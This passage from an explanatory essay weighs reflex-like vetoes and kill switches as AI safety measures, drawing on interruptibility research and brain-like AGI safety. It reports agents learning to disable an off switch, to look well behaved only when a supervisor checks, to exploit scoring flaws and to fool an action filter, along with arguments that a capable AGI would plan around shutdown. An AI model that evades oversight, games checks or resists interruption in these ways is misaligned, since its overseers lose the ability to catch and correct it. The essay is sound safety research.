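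False alarms can also persist because the response keeps the agent from discovering that they are false. Mahajan models a similar problem with injuries. Investigating an injury hurts but provides information about whether it has healed, and in the model, restricting that information can lead to chronic pain.

Making each false alarm less disruptive might work better than making the trigger less sensitive. If the override halts the machine for two seconds and then lets it continue, 100 false alarms take less than four minutes, so the owner has little reason to turn the override off. But the pause helps only if the danger passes in that time, or if a person or a slower process uses it to decide what to do next.

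### A bias and a veto

The Pavlovian responses in most of these experiments are biases that make an action more or less likely, whereas a triggered veto always prevents the action. This difference matters most when an agent has many chances to do harm.

A bias that stops a harmful act 99 times in 100 still leaves about a 63% risk of at least one failure over 100 independent chances. To keep that risk down to 1%, the bias would have to work 99.99% of the time. Researchers have not measured reliability close to that in omission or go/no-go tasks.

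A larger reward cannot outweigh a fixed response that vetoes an action. But the veto reliably prevents harm only if it triggers in the right situations and the agent has no other way to do the same harm.

| Override | Risk of at least one harmful act in 100 chances |
|---|---|
| Bias that works 99% of the time | 63% |
| Veto that recognizes every harmful act | 0% |
| Veto that misses 1% of harmful acts, which the agent meets at random | 63% |
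| The same veto, with a planner that seeks out profitable acts it misses | Close to 100% |

In the third row, replacing the bias with a veto gains nothing. Failures now come from an inaccurate trigger rather than a weak response. The last row assumes that some of the acts the trigger misses are rewarding and that the planner can find them. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

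The risk also depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose one agent in 100 has a lasting flaw that makes its override fail every time, while the others' overrides always work. The owner of one agent then faces a 1% risk of harm over 100 chances, instead of the 63% risk with independent failures. But if that agent is flawed, it will do harm at every opportunity. If a company makes 100 identical copies, either all of them have the flaw or none do, so testing more copies in the same situations would reveal nothing new.

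Byrnes suggests applying something like a veto to plans. If an AGI simply added up its scores for a plan, an excellent score on one measure could make up for a catastrophic score on another, so he would consider requiring an acceptable score on each safety measure. Most of the scores would still come from learned predictors, which can be wrong.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

An override can also change what the agent learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that a kill switch is easy to install, but that it is hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

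*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for outdoor work is 0.5. A robot that treats the shutdowns as part of the task will stay inside, although its designers care more about the boxes outside. For the same reason, a robot in another setting might learn to disable its off switch.

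Whether an agent learns this way depends on its learning rule. Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next:

- Q-learning: new Q = Q + η(r + γ × value of the best next action − Q)
- Sarsa: new Q = Q + η(r + γ × value of the next action taken − Q)

Suppose a robot has learned that a doorway leads to a job worth 10, but an override now makes it stop at the doorway every time, and stopping is worth 0. The walk to the doorway earns no reward, and the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.9. Q-learning values going to the doorway at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is still walking through. Sarsa values it at 0, because the robot always stops there. If another route is worth 6, the Q-learner keeps going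 to the doorway, while the Sarsa learner takes the other route, which may be harmless or may lead to the job the override was meant to prevent.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, Q-learning eventually finds the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent. Sarsa does not, but a slightly modified version does. It updates its values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the override imposed.

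Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to anything that changes an agent's actions, including filters, supervisors and physical damage. They tested four algorithms on a task that the agent could do in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. In either place, the agent could earn one extra point by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked whether the agent would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

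| Algorithm | What the agent learned to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Choose reality and try to exploit the flaw in both places | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose reality, and exploit the flaw there but not in the simulation | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same behavior in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and modified Sarsa learned as if the supervisor did not exist. Ordinary Sarsa accounted for what the supervisor would do later, but not for how the supervisor's check depended on its own policy. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and move toward those that score highest, so they treated the supervisor as another part of the world that affects the score.

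Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest score are arguably the most desirable here. These agents kept trying to exploit the flaw and the supervisor kept catching them, so the designers could see that the scoring needed fixing. The agents with the highest score looked well behaved whenever the supervisor checked.

### The price of ignoring an override

An agent that learns as if overrides did not exist may also ignore other changes to its actions. Langlois and Everitt showed this in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves would then be random.

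Q-learning and modified Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Modified Sarsa wavered between strategies in some runs of the off-switch task, probably because its training was unstable. The whisky and the supervisor both replaced the agent's chosen actions with others, and each algorithm either took these replacements into account in both tasks or ignored them in both.

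Designers can sometimes get the desired behavior in both cases by choosing which action the agent records. Q-learning ignores the replacement if the agent records the action that was carried out, but plans for it if the agent records the action it originally chose, because the replacement then appears to be part of the environment. A designer could therefore record the original action for whisky and the replacement for the off switch, but would need to know beforehand which replacements the agent should plan for.

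The guarantees also depend on strict conditions. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can reach any situation from any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. An override that always worked could prevent this, so the proof uses one that sometimes fails, with a probability that shrinks toward zero. For an idealized planning agent, they set the failure probability at step t to 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, the override would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. That might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a robot getting wet, but not if someone could be killed. Engineers could use an override that never failed, but then the proof would no longer guarantee what the agent learns.

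Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward. Their method prevents interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. If the reward is wrong, an agent whose learning ignores the override will keep attempting the harmful act, as the Q-learners did in the supervised task, so the override will have to work every time.

### Would a capable planner ignore it?

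Orseau and Armstrong prove that interrupting an idealized planner need not teach it to prevent further interruptions, even though it can eventually learn to behave well in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. They offer this planner as a counterexample to some researchers' worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. No computer could run the planner, but the proof shows that great planning ability does not by itself imply resistance.

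Researchers now correct a misbehaving agent by turning it off, changing its reward or training, and trying again. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that this will stop working for the kind of AGI he thinks people will build, once it plans well enough in the real world. If the AGI wants something its programmers do not, it will plan around their possible intervention as it would any other obstacle, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. He does not think every motivation leads to this problem, which he says comes mainly from wanting the world to be a certain way in the future, especially the distant future.

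The two positions are compatible, because Orseau and Armstrong show that a suitable agent is possible in principle, while Byrnes predicts what developers will make in practice. The architecture Byrnes describes gives his prediction some support, because its cortex learns to predict what the agent will sense and would probably learn to predict the agent's fixed responses too. People know about some of their own fixed responses and can plan around them. For example, someone who always blinks when putting in eye drops may ask a friend to hold the eyelid open. To keep an AGI from planning around its overrides, designers would have to stop it from using such knowledge, which is harder than choosing an update rule for a table of action values.

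Langlois and Everitt think designers could blind agents to parts of their environment to make them easier to control. Competition might discourage this, since an agent that keeps walking to a blocked doorway earns less than one that takes another route.

### Drives instead of reflexes

Byrnes's own proposals rely mainly on an AGI's goals. *Two paths forward* sets out two approaches. In "Controlled AGI", designers try to shape what the AGI is trying to do more or less directly. In "Social-instinct AGI", they first work out how some of the innate drives in the human Steering Subsystem operate, then model the AGI's drives on them. Both would use built-in machinery to shape the planner's goals, so it would have less reason to look for a way around its restrictions. His 2026 revision accordingly makes designing reward functions a research priority.

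More recently, Byrnes has focused on two social drives. One makes other people's pleasure rewarding and their suffering unpleasant. He thinks this drive alone could produce an AGI that maximized pleasure regardless of everything else, for instance by keeping everyone on drugs. The other makes other people's approval rewarding, which in humans also leads to pride in being honest and following norms. He hopes this second drive would restrain the first. But human honesty might depend partly on the possibility of getting caught, so he is unsure whether the drive would still work in an AGI much more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted.

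Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly proposes that evolution gave the brain many specialized cost functions, each of which measures how well a part of the cortex is doing and trains it to do better. Because these functions influence behavior through learning, they can deal with situations that no fixed movement would suit, but they provide little protection until the learning has happened.

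Mahajan gives reflexes a larger role early on, while outcomes are uncertain, but also regards Pavlovian misbehavior as a defect. Mahajan and Byrnes differ mainly over timing, since Byrnes worries most about what will still guide an AGI after years of learning in the real world.

### Which uses are easiest to defend

The case for a fixed response depends on what the response has to detect and how well the agent can plan around it. The order below is a judgment based on evidence from animals and simple agents, since nobody has compared these uses in a brain-like AGI.

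| Use, from most to least defensible | What the trigger has to detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A brief halt | Contact, excessive force or a stop signal | Stopping can itself be harmful |
| Protection during early learning | A few known physical dangers | The agent may not learn to avoid them by itself |
| Caution in unfamiliar conditions | A mismatch between what the agent expects and what it senses | Harmful acts can be familiar |
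| Enforcing abstract norms on a capable planner | The agent's beliefs and intentions | The trigger is unreliable and the planner can work around it |

A brief halt is the least demanding use of a fixed response. Sensors can detect force directly, the same movement suits most cases, and a false alarm delays the agent by seconds. The halt also doesn't need to solve the problem that caused it, because a person or the agent's own planner can take over afterwards. However, Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent that ignores interruptions will not prepare for planned ones, so it may leave a task in a bad state when someone switches it off at the same time every night. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

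A fixed response is more useful early in learning, when the agent doesn't yet know which actions are dangerous. It is also harder to evade then, because the agent can't plan well enough to find a way around it. The evidence from animals is most relevant to this stage too. Deciding when to remove the protection is harder. An agent may not learn to avoid actions that are always blocked, so designers would need to test it without the protection somewhere it can do no damage.

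An advantage of caution in unfamiliar conditions is that triggering it does not require a concept of harm. Mahajan describes robots that learn what a routine movement should feel like and respond when something is different, which lets them detect faults. This suits a robot arm that repeats a few movements. A general AGI would meet unfamiliar situations constantly, especially if its designers wanted it to invent things. Byrnes considers making such an AGI reject any plan that takes it into unfamiliar territory. He thinks an AGI that was sometimes paralyzed by doubt could still do useful work, as long as nobody put it in charge of an emergency. He would prefer one that could ask for clarification and then continue. Neither version would help prevent a harmful act the AGI had performed many times before.

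Enforcing a norm such as honesty is the hardest case, because the trigger problem is at its worst and no simple bodily response replaces a lie with the truth. Silence can mislead people too. A capable planner could also pursue the same goal through many statements and actions, only some of which the trigger would recognize. Human aversion to harming others offers little reassurance, since it did not stop people from carrying out pretend attacks in Cushman's experiment. A fixed response might still help by alerting a supervisor, who could check a suspicious statement before anyone relied on it. But the supervisor would have to keep catching deception for as long as the planner had a reason to deceive people.
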